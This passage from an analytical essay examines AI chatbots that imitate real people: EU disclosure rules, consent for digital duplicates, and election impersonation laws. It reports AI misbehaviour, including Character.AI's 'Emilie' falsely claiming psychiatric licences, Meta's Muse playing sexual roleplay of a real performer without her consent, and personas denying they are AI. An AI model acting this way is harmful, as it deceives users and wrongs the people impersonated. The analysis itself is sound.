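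Companies also have a commercial reason to make reminders less noticeable. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people in a US sample liked a chatbot less and had less confidence in it when it mentioned being an AI. The persona may also contradict the label. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that longer persona descriptions made models less likely to disclose that they were AI when users asked, even if the descriptions gave no instruction about disclosure. Adding an instruction to disclose increased disclosure in one company's text chats but had little effect in its voice chats. A user of the actress's companion might therefore see an "AI" label on the screen while the companion denies being AI in her voice.

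None of these experiments had people talk at length with a labelled chatbot of a real person and then measured what they thought of that person. Until one does, the evidence has to come from studies of fake videos and of companion chatbots that don't imitate a living person. This gap hardly matters for the actress's complaint, which doesn't depend on what users believe.

### What Article 50 requires

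Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires labels and has separate rules for chatbots and deepfakes.

Under the Act, a company that provides a chatbot must design it so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that users need to know from the moment of contact, and that a reference in the fine print is not enough. The rule covers text-only personas, which the new laws on digital replicas leave out. But the notice only has to say that the user is talking to AI, not that the person imitated hasn't agreed, so a chatbot can comply with the Act and still impersonate someone. Users might easily assume that the person has agreed, since Meta launched chatbots in 2023 with the faces of celebrities who had agreed.

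Under the Act, anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform people about public affairs may also have to label it, unless a human has reviewed it. The voter-information chatbot might fall under the rule on text, but it is unclear whether an answer to one voter in a private chat counts as published.

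A lighter rule applies if a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. Its maker only has to disclose that the work contains such content, in a way that doesn't spoil it. The comedian in Case A could add a cloned voice to his parody of a head of government and put the notice on the opening screen rather than interrupt each joke. But if the chatbot starts giving serious advice about pensions, the lighter rule might not cover that part of the conversation, because it is no longer evidently satire.

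The Act also requires companies to put machine-readable marks, which people usually can't see, in AI-generated content. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed this duty for systems already on the market before 2 August. The new deadline is 2 December 2026, according to Notebookcheck. These marks could help a platform identify a cloned voice after someone has removed the visible label, but a screenshot of a text chat may carry no mark.

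Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. Article 50 is a mild form of the falsehood view, since it requires companies to be honest about what the content is but not to get anyone's permission. It does not replace the stricter laws. According to the Act's introductory text, meeting these duties does not show that a company's use of AI is lawful, so the actress could still sue over a perfectly labelled companion under German or French personality rights.

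### The chatbot that said it was a psychiatrist

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over a character called Emilie. A user had created Emilie, and by mid-April the character had logged more than 45,000 interactions, according to the law firm Dechert. Emilie is not known to be based on a living person, but the case tests how much it helps a company to tell users that a chat is fiction.

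Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI chatbot calls itself a doctor* (2026) recounts a complaint about a chatbot called Emilie. A state employee opened an account and told Emilie that he felt tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment, which it said was within its remit "as a Doctor". It claimed to hold British and Pennsylvania psychiatric licences, and gave a Pennsylvania licence number that the state says was invalid.

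The company replies that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. It argues that a user who knows a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character says. Similar reasoning helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit, in which the reader had seen warnings about errors.

Pennsylvania responds that its case doesn't depend on whether anyone relied on the chatbot's claims. The state's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence to pose as a doctor, and the state says Emilie did that by using the title and giving a licence number. The state also argues that users really are deceived, as Levy (2026) reports, and has asked for a preliminary injunction.

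The state has the better argument where a character gives advice that somebody could act on. Emilie responded to what a user said about his own health and gave a false answer to a direct question about her licence. A disclaimer at the edge of the screen is a weak correction to that answer. Nobody prosecutes an actor for playing a surgeon on television, and the company's argument is stronger for characters who, like that surgeon, stay inside a story and don't ask viewers about their symptoms or offer them appointments.

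On 26 May 2026, New York's Senate passed a chatbot bill with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Operators could be held liable under it even if they had told users that they were talking to a machine.

If Emilie had had the name of a practising psychiatrist, that psychiatrist would have had her own grounds for complaint, even if the disclaimer stopped patients from trusting the advice. She would have been presented as giving advice she never agreed to give, and some of the 45,000 chats might have made people think slightly less of her.

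## What consent must cover, and whether public figures need to give it

People usually consent to something specific, such as an operation or the broadcast of an interview. Someone who licenses their persona to a chatbot agrees to statements that the model will write later, in response to users' questions. A practising psychiatrist asked to lend her name to a chatbot like Emilie, for example, could not read its advice before agreeing.

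### Agreeing to unwritten words

Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, licensed such a chatbot in 2025. In *Love Algorithmically*, Galloway (2025) says he receives 20 to 30 thoughtful emails a day asking for advice and can answer only a fraction of them. A former student instructor of his, now at Google, proposed a chatbot that could answer in his place. According to Google, the chatbot drew on more than 1,200 of his books, podcasts, blog posts and videos, and built on his advice series, "Office Hours".

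A recorded episode of "Office Hours" is easy to license because Galloway has heard the question, chosen to answer it and had the chance to cut anything he regretted. The licence mainly has to settle who may use the recording, for how long and at what price. He could choose the chatbot's material and set limits on it, but he couldn't approve its answers. A user might ask whether to leave a marriage or put all her savings into one company, and the chatbot could reply at once with advice he had never considered.

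A licence for a persona therefore has to cover more, including source material, topics and audience. Source material is the simplest of these. Galloway's chatbot used his public work, and the company would have had to ask him separately for his private emails. Topics are harder to control. His chatbot was supposed to avoid giving mental health advice, and it directed users to crisis hotlines if they mentioned self-harm, but somebody who asks about a career may be in despair without saying so. The safeguards also excluded under-18s, which works only if the company can tell how old its users are.

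Galloway took no payment, but when a licensor does, the form of payment matters, because someone paid by the minute has a reason to want long conversations. Duration is also more complicated than for a recording, which stays the same for the whole term, because a company can replace the model behind a persona partway through and the new model may answer differently. If the licensor wants mistakes corrected, someone may have to read users' private conversations to find them.

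Galloway withdrew after six hours. He had read about young men who killed themselves after forming intense relationships with companion apps, and feared that the same could happen to someone who sought guidance from a copy of him. He doesn't mention any bad answer from the chatbot. A licence that let him leave only if Google broke its terms would not have helped him, because he had changed his mind about the whole idea. Google has since extended the programme to participating YouTube creators, according to Tubefilter's *Google is churning YouTubers into chatbots. Historically, that has not gone well* (2025).

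The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call such copies "digital duplicates". Danaher introduces their proposal on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024). They think it is permissible to create and use a duplicate if it meets five conditions:

- The person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It has at least some positive value.
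- Other people who deal with it know what it is.
- Somebody has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

Meeting all five is enough, but Danaher and Nyholm leave open whether a duplicate that fails one could still be acceptable.

For consent to be informed, they say, people must know who is copying them and why, and must be able to try the duplicate before anyone else uses it. People can withdraw consent later, and the company must ask for it again if it plans to change the duplicate's form or use. These are good rules for a persona whose model may change. But a trial is less helpful than it sounds, because a week of testing may never cover what a lonely user asks late at night.

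### Regret after the launch

The influencer Caryn Marjorie had less success controlling her copy. *The $1-a-minute 'virtual girlfriend' bot has seen a surge in users* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that Marjorie and a team of developers combined 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos with OpenAI's GPT-4 to create CarynAI. Fans spent $70,000 on it in the first week, according to The Conversation. Marjorie had expected it to talk to them much as she would. Users became increasingly sexually aggressive, and she said many of the chat logs were too frightening to discuss.

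She also worried about the users. She told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that CarynAI accepted only 500 new users a day because some fans had spent thousands of dollars in a few days. One fan had built a shrine-like wall of her photographs with the chatbot's encouragement. The daily limit slowed the growth of CarynAI's audience but didn't change what the chatbot said to existing users.

The Conversation writes that Marjorie shut the project down less than eight months after its release. But 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* found that the service stopped working shortly after the company's chief executive was arrested on an unrelated matter. Whatever her contract said, the chatbot depended on someone else's company. A licensor in her position needs a way to switch the persona off herself and some right to see what it says.

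Even a person who can switch off their digital copy may not be able to stop others from imitating it. Zohny (2025) points out in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy* that somebody could interview the copy at length, record its answers and train a new model on them. That model could stay in use after the person withdrew from the original agreement. Danaher and Nyholm consider reducing such risks the hardest of their conditions to meet, and Danaher declined to have himself duplicated when the subject came up on Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that their conditions need to be backed by enforceable legal rights. Such rights would help much more against a company that ignores a withdrawal than against an anonymous copier.

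### What one person's consent cannot settle

Marjorie could agree to the use of her own identity, but not to the effect on her fans. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) helps separate these interests. It defines a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on one person's data to simulate that person's behaviour in new situations. It distinguishes the target, whom the model imitates, from the model's creator, its operator and the "interactor", who deals with it. Galloway was the target, Google was the creator and operator, and the young men he worried about were interactors.

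These interests can conflict even when everybody knows the model is artificial. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine an online course that copies its teaching assistants. If one copy is rude, students may think less of the real assistant. If students abuse the copy, the harm to the assistant is less clear, but she might reasonably want a say in whether it happens. They also describe a tutoring company that copies its most popular tutor to cover sick days, then questions whether it still needs the tutor.

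A third party may also have a claim to the real person. In one of Danaher and Nyholm's examples, a busy man makes a duplicate of himself to chat with his wife each evening. He consents and she knows what it is, but she wanted his attention. Copying may also affect the licensor's value to other people. An answer from Galloway, for example, means something partly because he can write so few. *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (Nyholm, 2024) continues an exchange with critics about whether people become less valuable when copies make them less scarce.

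Hurshman, Voinea and 21 colleagues, including Nyholm, have since proposed a broader framework in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (2026). They argue that duplicates should be tools for particular contexts, judged mainly by harm and proportionality. Permission to use a person's information is one of four supporting values, alongside transparency, authenticity and appropriate access, and its weight can differ between, say, medicine and entertainment. This framework is more flexible than the five conditions, but it makes it easier for a company to argue that its product is useful enough to excuse the lack of permission.

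### Being wronged without deception

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. She considers whether they deceive viewers and what their makers intended, but finds that their most distinctive wrong is using digital data of someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She thinks people have a moral right to protection against this because face and voice are so closely tied to identity. This objection applies even when viewers know a video is fake, because the video still shows the person's own face doing something the person would refuse to do.

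In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) says that existing accounts, including de Ruiter's, focus on harm and so miss part of the wrong. He argues that people have a legitimate interest in deciding what others may do with their image, and that a deepfake can wrong them by overriding that authority even if it does no harm. This criticism seems a poor fit for de Ruiter, because her test depends on what the person would object to, which need not involve harm.

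The two views still differ in some cases. Suppose a company makes a flattering video of a retired teacher without asking her, and she would have said yes. Under De Ruiter's test she has little to complain about, but Kirkpatrick could say that the company made a decision that was hers to make. Kirkpatrick's view fits persona chatbots better, because nobody can work out whether a person would object to sentences the chatbot hasn't produced yet.

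Both arguments are about faces and voices. They are less convincing for a text-only chatbot that just imitates a columnist's prose, but somewhat more convincing if it also uses her name and writes in the first person, because readers then connect each new sentence with her.

### Whether public figures have already agreed

Some people argue that public figures consent to simulation by entering public life, because ministers who seek power and actors who seek an audience know that strangers will discuss and imitate them.

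But nobody can refuse this supposed consent. A minister who announced that she no longer agreed to criticism would still receive it, and rightly. People may discuss her because her decisions affect them. That justifies the freedom to discuss her better than implied consent does, and it also limits that freedom to what people need to discuss, which is mostly her public acts and statements.

Anyone may quote, summarise or attack a public figure's recorded positions. A chatbot that answers as a minister but keeps to her speeches and votes adds little to a searchable archive, so it would be strange to require her permission. The case for requiring permission is stronger when the chatbot uses her voice, because the public has an interest in what she said but rarely in hearing a machine say new things in her voice, unless the point is satire.

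Simulating intimacy with a real person is the clearest case where consent is needed, even if that person's public work is sexual. Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*, describes how the adult performer Vanniall learned that fans were practising conversations with her on chatbots, then posed as a fan to test Muse, Meta's AI agent. In an early reply, Muse refused to simulate her agreeing to sex, explaining that "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." That was right, but Muse later played an explicit version of her that went along with every advance. Choosing what to perform and sell did not mean Vanniall had agreed to be available to any fan who typed a request.

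Invented opinions fall between the public record and private life. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) describes "illocutionary wronging", in which someone must make statements they would rather avoid in order to deny or correct a fake. If a chatbot imitating a novelist tells users that she regrets having children, the novelist must either discuss a subject she has always kept private or leave the answer uncorrected. McIlroy-Young and colleagues add that accuracy can make this worse. People dismiss a poor imitation's mistakes, but they are more likely to believe invented answers from a model that is usually right.

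It seems reasonable to require consent when a chatbot presents invented opinions as what a real person thinks, but not when the invention is plainly satire or fiction.

Fame also comes in degrees. If ten million strangers watch a schoolboy fall off his bicycle, he has not sought public life, and the public has little to discuss about him beyond the fall.

### Private people and those who know them

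An ordinary person is most likely to be simulated by someone who already has their messages. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that a free tool of the same name spread in 2026 among young Chinese workers worried about losing their jobs to AI. According to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, the tool turns chat logs, emails, documents and screenshots into a package of instructions for an AI agent. One part records how the person works, and another records how they talk and behave. By late May, the tool's public gallery listed 215 packages from 165 contributors, though some were not copies of colleagues.

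The tool also has settings for celebrities and relationships, and its creator, who goes by titanwings, lists exes in the second group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relationships need stronger consent and privacy protections, and recommend keeping the packages local and easy to delete. Users can correct a copy by typing "he would not say that", or restore an earlier version. These controls are sensible, but only the person who made the copy has them. An ex-boyfriend may never learn that the copy exists, so he can't correct or delete it.

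A man's former partner has every right to keep and reread his old messages. But a chatbot copy of him lets her continue a relationship that he ended, and he might reasonably object to that.

If a student makes a chatbot that imitates a girl in their class, it might reach only 30 people, but all of them know her. A minister can answer a false persona at a press conference, and people can compare it with years of the minister's public statements. The girl has no press conference or public record, and she may be too young to give valid consent.

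Employers have a different advantage, since they can ask for consent from people who need the job. *When workers become ‘skills’* cites reports by the Chinese news outlet Caixin that firms have trained "digital workers" on former employees' chats, documents and patterns of decision-making, then used them to carry on the employees' tasks. An employee who signed a general clause about company data years earlier has hardly agreed to this use.

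The employer usually doesn't need the persona. Zhou and colleagues' tool can produce a package containing only the work knowledge, such as an engineer's habit of checking security first in a code review. A company could put that rule in a manual without using her name or her way of talking. She might still deserve payment for the knowledge, but she would not appear to be answering her colleagues' questions after she left.

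### When nobody needs to ask

Requiring permission every time would stop some useful and fairly harmless simulations. An employee who wants to practise asking for a raise can't reasonably ask the boss for permission to simulate the conversation. American presidential candidates have long rehearsed debates against an aide who plays the opponent, without the opponent's permission.

Danaher and Nyholm consider a similar objection, that if someone may throw darts at a picture of their boss in private, they may also build a duplicate of the boss for the same purpose. They reply that a duplicate may not stay private, and that recreating how a person thinks and talks uses more personal data than a picture does. Both points are good, but they apply much more to copies made from private archives than to a short prompt that the employee deletes afterwards.

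Teachers have a good case too. Students could learn a lot from questioning a central bank governor simulated from published speeches, if the teacher points out where the answers depart from the record. In research, a veto could defeat the purpose. Herbold and colleagues needed to simulate *Question Time* panellists to find out how convincing such imitations are, and results limited to willing panellists would have been less informative. Researchers who need private material can usually ask for it. Zohny mentions a project that simulated 1,052 people using two-hour interviews with them.

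A journalist might practise an interview with a simulated minister, much as they might practise with a colleague playing the minister. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that people may feel differently about being interviewed if they know the journalist has rehearsed on a model of them for days. A minister who has also prepared for the interview has little cause to object. But publishing the simulated answers goes beyond preparation, because it attributes statements to the minister that the minister never made.

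Rehearsal can also give one person too much power over another. Someone preparing for a date could try dozens of approaches on a model of the other person and learn which ones work. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare this to the time loop in the film *Groundhog Day*. People normally have to risk revealing something about themselves to learn intimate things about someone else, but the model removes that risk. Vanniall's test suggests a worse outcome, where a fan practises on a copy that never refuses and then meets the woman herself.

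The consent objection is much weaker if a simulation has a specific purpose, a small audience that knows what it is, and no cloned voice or sexual content. The user should also rely on public material where possible, keep the answers unpublished and delete the persona afterwards. Such a simulation is close to rehearsing an argument in one's head. Private messages are the hardest to fit within these limits, because uploading a colleague's messages to a commercial chatbot gives them to a company, even if the user never shows anyone the replies.

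## Chatbots that speak as politicians during elections

Most voters never get to question a candidate. A chatbot that speaks as the candidate can answer questions from all of them at any hour, using speeches, votes and policy papers that few people would read. For a candidate who can't afford television advertising, it may be the cheapest way to talk to thousands of people individually.

A chatbot that speaks as a candidate can make promises the candidate never made or give the wrong date for the election. It can also tell a landlord that rent controls will end and a tenant that they will stay. Politicians have long adjusted what they say to their audience, but anyone who hears a speech can repeat it to a reporter. Only the user sees a private chat, so opponents and journalists may never learn what the chatbot said.

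### Who runs the chatbot

Takahiro Anno, an independent, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar of himself that answered 8,600 questions from voters. He finished fifth of 56 candidates, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), which calls his avatar perhaps the most effective use of such technology. His result doesn't show how many votes the avatar won him. The same source partly credits AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video for Jason Palmer's victory over Joe Biden in American Samoa's Democratic primary, but only 91 people voted.

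A candidate who runs her own chatbot has consented to being simulated, and voters know who is responsible for its mistakes. If it promises every family a nursery place, a reporter can ask whether she stands by that. She must either honour a promise she didn't make or admit that her chatbot is unreliable, so she has a good reason to keep its answers close to her programme.

Supporters can also build a chatbot of a candidate they like. In January 2024, Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs had started a super PAC, We Deserve Better, to support him. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on a campaign but may not coordinate that spending with the candidate.) We Deserve Better hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which used OpenAI's technology to talk with voters in real time. The bot carried a disclaimer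 that it was an AI tool, according to NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024).

OpenAI suspended Delphi's account a few days before the New Hampshire primary. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's rules prohibited "political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent", as The Tribune's *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* reports. Delphi took the bot down and said it had mistakenly believed OpenAI's terms allowed it.

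Dean.Bot supported Phillips and disclosed that it was AI, so a rule against hostile or undisclosed simulations would not have applied to it. A rule requiring his consent would have applied, but American campaign-finance law makes it awkward for a candidate to consent. If Phillips had approved what the bot said, regulators might have treated the super PAC's spending as coordinated with his campaign.

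The best-known deception in that primary was a recorded phone call. A clone of Biden's voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Phillips's campaign, commissioned the call. Unlike the recording, a chatbot with the same voice could have reassured a voter who doubted the message, or asked where she lived and told her that her polling station had closed.

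### What a simulated politician gets wrong

Even a carefully built persona will misstate some of a politician's positions. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) instructed four language models to act as each of 710 members of the parliament and vote on 47 proposals from 2024. The most successful version gave the model the member's name, party, country and a few other facts, along with speeches from the debate with the names removed.

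The best model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. A program that always guessed the most common vote would have scored 0.666, because members voted in favour about 77 percent of the time. The model almost never predicted an abstention. The tested models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

The models predicted the votes of centre-left and liberal members best and those of members at the left and right edges worst. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with invented ones that took the opposite side, personas from the edge groups changed their votes much more often than centrist ones did. A voter-information service that simulated every candidate in a race might therefore misrepresent candidates at the edges most, even if its makers were neutral. A persistent user might also persuade the persona of such a candidate to abandon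 the candidate's real position.

When the models generated reasons before voting, they sometimes gave plausible arguments, with details from the politician's own life, for a position the politician had not taken. Kreutner and colleagues list this among their ethical concerns but don't say how often it happened. It may matter more to voters than the error rate, because anyone can check a vote of "in favour" against the parliament's records, while "I grew up on a farm, so I could not oppose this" sounds like something only the politician would know. British readers in Herbold and colleagues' study found simulated answers more authentic than real ones, which suggests that many voters would not think to check.

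### How far chatbots move voters

Researchers have tested chatbots that argue for a candidate far more than chatbots that speak as the candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk with a chatbot that campaigned for one of the top two candidates in a national election. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then chatted for about six minutes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot had little effect on people who already agreed with it, but that one supporting the candidate they opposed could move them almost four points. In similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved around ten points.

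These effects are large for a short conversation, and bigger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. But the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

A companion study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. They also warn that the chatbots' factual claims were not always accurate, especially when supporting right-wing positions.

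In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a short chat in favour of immigration moved opinions by 0.363 points on the researchers' scale, and 0.206 points of that shift remained five weeks later. The chatbot did about as well as a human-made video that the researchers had chosen because it was unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders, including elite debaters, who had strong incentives to win. Across four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade, the AI was more persuasive.

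The most realistic experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez and Nikolovski, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. For another group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, but this barely changed their views.

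This result is reassuring about general assistants, because people mostly use them for things other than politics, but less so about chatbots that speak as a candidate, because anyone who opens one has come to talk about politics.

None of these chatbots spoke as a real politician. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which comes a little closer to a campaign setting, asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a call from "an AI campaign chatbot" and found a penalty for using AI, but that chatbot spoke for a campaign, not as a candidate. A chatbot imitating a candidate could be more persuasive than these chatbots because voters want to hear from the candidate, or less persuasive because the imitation annoys them.

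Opinion shifts are also a poor measure of the harm in Case D, the voter-information chatbot. Changing your mind because of a good argument does you no harm. But if a voter who already liked the candidate now supports her because of an invented promise about a factory, his rating of her on a 100-point scale might not change at all.

### Brazil's ban on simulated candidates

Brazil forbids campaigns to use chatbots that speak as politicians. Its highest electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, writes detailed rules for campaigning and added a clause on chatbots in 2024 through Resolution 23.732. Campaigns may use chatbots and avatars to communicate with people if they meet the labelling rules, but the clause prohibits "any simulation of conversation with the candidate or another real person". TRE-MT, the regional electoral court in Mato Grosso, quotes the clause in its slides on AI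 and elections.

Under the clause, a campaign can still offer a labelled cartoon character that explains its programme, but not a copy of the candidate, even if the candidate consents. Anno's avatar would therefore have been illegal. The clause doesn't mention voice or appearance, so it seems to include text-only chatbots, which most laws on digital replicas don't cover.

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral tightened its rules before the October 2026 election with *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Platforms must immediately remove content or shut down a service that breaches the chatbot clause, either on their own initiative or on a judge's order. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new synthetic content that uses a candidate's image, voice or statements, even if it is labelled. If a claimant would find it too hard to prove that content is fake, the judge may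 require the publisher to prove that it is lawful.

The resolution also binds companies that offer AI systems. Their products may not recommend candidates, express electoral preferences or advise people how to vote, even when a user asks. A general assistant that agreed to play a candidate and asked for the user's vote would probably break this rule, even if no campaign was involved.

Candidates can face penalties beyond the loss of a chatbot. A companion resolution by the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) treats unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power. One of the court's judges said offenders would lose their seats for such abuses, according to the court's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

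In August 2026 the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral enforced the labelling rule against a realistic synthetic video of public figures that had no label and had reached a large audience. The court reasoned that the missing label made the dispute a matter of compulsory transparency rather than protected political criticism. That reasoning would not settle a case about a clearly labelled persona, but the chatbot clause bans such personas anyway.

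### South Korea's 90 days

South Korea has a narrower ban. During Yoon Suk-yeol's successful 2022 presidential campaign, his team released videos in which an AI copy of him answered voters' questions with lines his staff had written. Since January 2024, the law has forbidden campaigning in the 90 days before an election with AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality. The ban applies even if the candidate approves and the material is labeled. Before the 90-day period, such material is allowed if it is labeled. Violating the ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won.

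The Korean ban would stop a chatbot from speaking aloud as a candidate in the last three months before an election, but it would not stop a text-only one. Brazil's clause covers both kinds throughout the campaign. Both countries' rules apply to candidates who simulate themselves as well as to critics who simulate them. This is fair to the critics, but voters lose useful chatbots along with misleading ones.

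### Why American laws have fared badly

Many American states have tried to restrict AI-generated election material, and federal judges have blocked several of the laws. The leading case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and soon signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

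One of the laws, AB 2839, covered realistic fake audio and video of candidates that was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Judge John Mendez blocked it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He gave his reasons in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

Because the law singled out speech by its content, Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and has restricted as little speech as possible. He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and cited the fake Biden calls. But he thought California had chosen censorship without showing that fact-checking, public education or narrower laws would fail. He also objected that the law penalized only fakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped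 one. Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, whereas under defamation law only the person harmed can.

The law required satirists to attach a notice that their work was manipulated, in letters so large that the notice would have filled the screen on many videos. California argued that the law still allowed satire, but Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Removing the size requirement would not have fixed the rule, because satire would still have needed a label while more harmful fakes did not.

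He also found the law too vague. The state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video. Whether a fake harms a candidate also depends on who sees it. A fake promise of open borders, for example, might please some voters and repel others.

Mendez had already struck down the companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed in September 2025. In a brief filed in March 2026, the challengers argued that AB 2655 is overridden by Section 230, which generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

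In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in a suit by the *Babylon Bee*, a satirical website. The act punished people who recklessly distributed deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. As in California, a disclaimer protected the distributor, but on a video it had to stay visible throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Park held that risk of harm was too speculative a standard and left officials too much room to punish views they disliked. Hawaii also conceded that defamation law already covered much of what the act banned, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

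In an early ruling in a similar case on 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters held that Montana's AI campaign ad law probably violated the First Amendment. A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add details such as pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates had complained to the state. Her order let the committee go ahead with its advertisements for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*).

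Mendez's order protects only the three plaintiffs who sued over AB 2839. Watters also limited her order to the people who had sued, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. In principle, either state could still try to enforce its law against anyone else, who would then have to go to court.

Minnesota's law is harsher than California's but is still in force. It criminalizes spreading realistic deepfakes of candidates without their consent before an election, has no exception for parody, and can bar an offending candidate from office. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged it together. The courts held that Kohls had no standing to sue because his videos were labeled as parody and so fell outside the law. The appeals court found that Franson had undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to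 Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). These rulings did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

In that case, one of the state's expert witnesses on the dangers of deepfakes cited a journal article that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge threw out his statement, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

All these disputes concern published pictures, recordings or videos. California's law covered only audio and visual media, so it would not have applied to the text-only chatbot in Case D. It might not have applied even if the chatbot had used a cloned voice, because a promise to save the factory is more likely to help the candidate than to harm her.

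### What still applies

Laws against lying about how to vote are much easier to defend in court. Hawaii already prohibits knowingly publishing false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, or about a candidate's withdrawal. A persona that falsely told voters "I have dropped out of the race" could break that law if its operator knew what it was saying. Mendez suggested that California could limit its own statute to such checkable facts. That limit fits chatbots well because it doesn't depend on a voice or a face.

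Proving knowledge could be difficult, though. A campaign worker who writes a false polling date into the chatbot's instructions knows it is false, but if the model generates a false date on its own, the operator may not find out until a voter complains.

In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need prior consent from the people they call. The rule would cover a chatbot that imitates a senator in unsolicited phone calls to voters, but not one that voters use on a website. It protects the person called, so whether the senator agreed to the imitation is irrelevant.

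The commission fined Kramer $6 million over the Biden calls. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. The facts were unusual, but the verdict suggests that older laws may not always cover the conduct that newer ones were meant to stop.

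Candidates and political committees in California must still disclose when AI has created or substantially altered their advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Wiley Rein lists New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey among the states with laws on candidate impersonation or political media.

### Whether a narrower ban could survive

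A legislature could ban simulated candidates only in the weeks before an election. Such a ban would be less burdensome but probably wouldn't survive a court challenge. California's law applied for 120 days before a vote and Hawaii's from February of an election year, and both failed in court. The last weeks of a campaign are also when political speech matters most.

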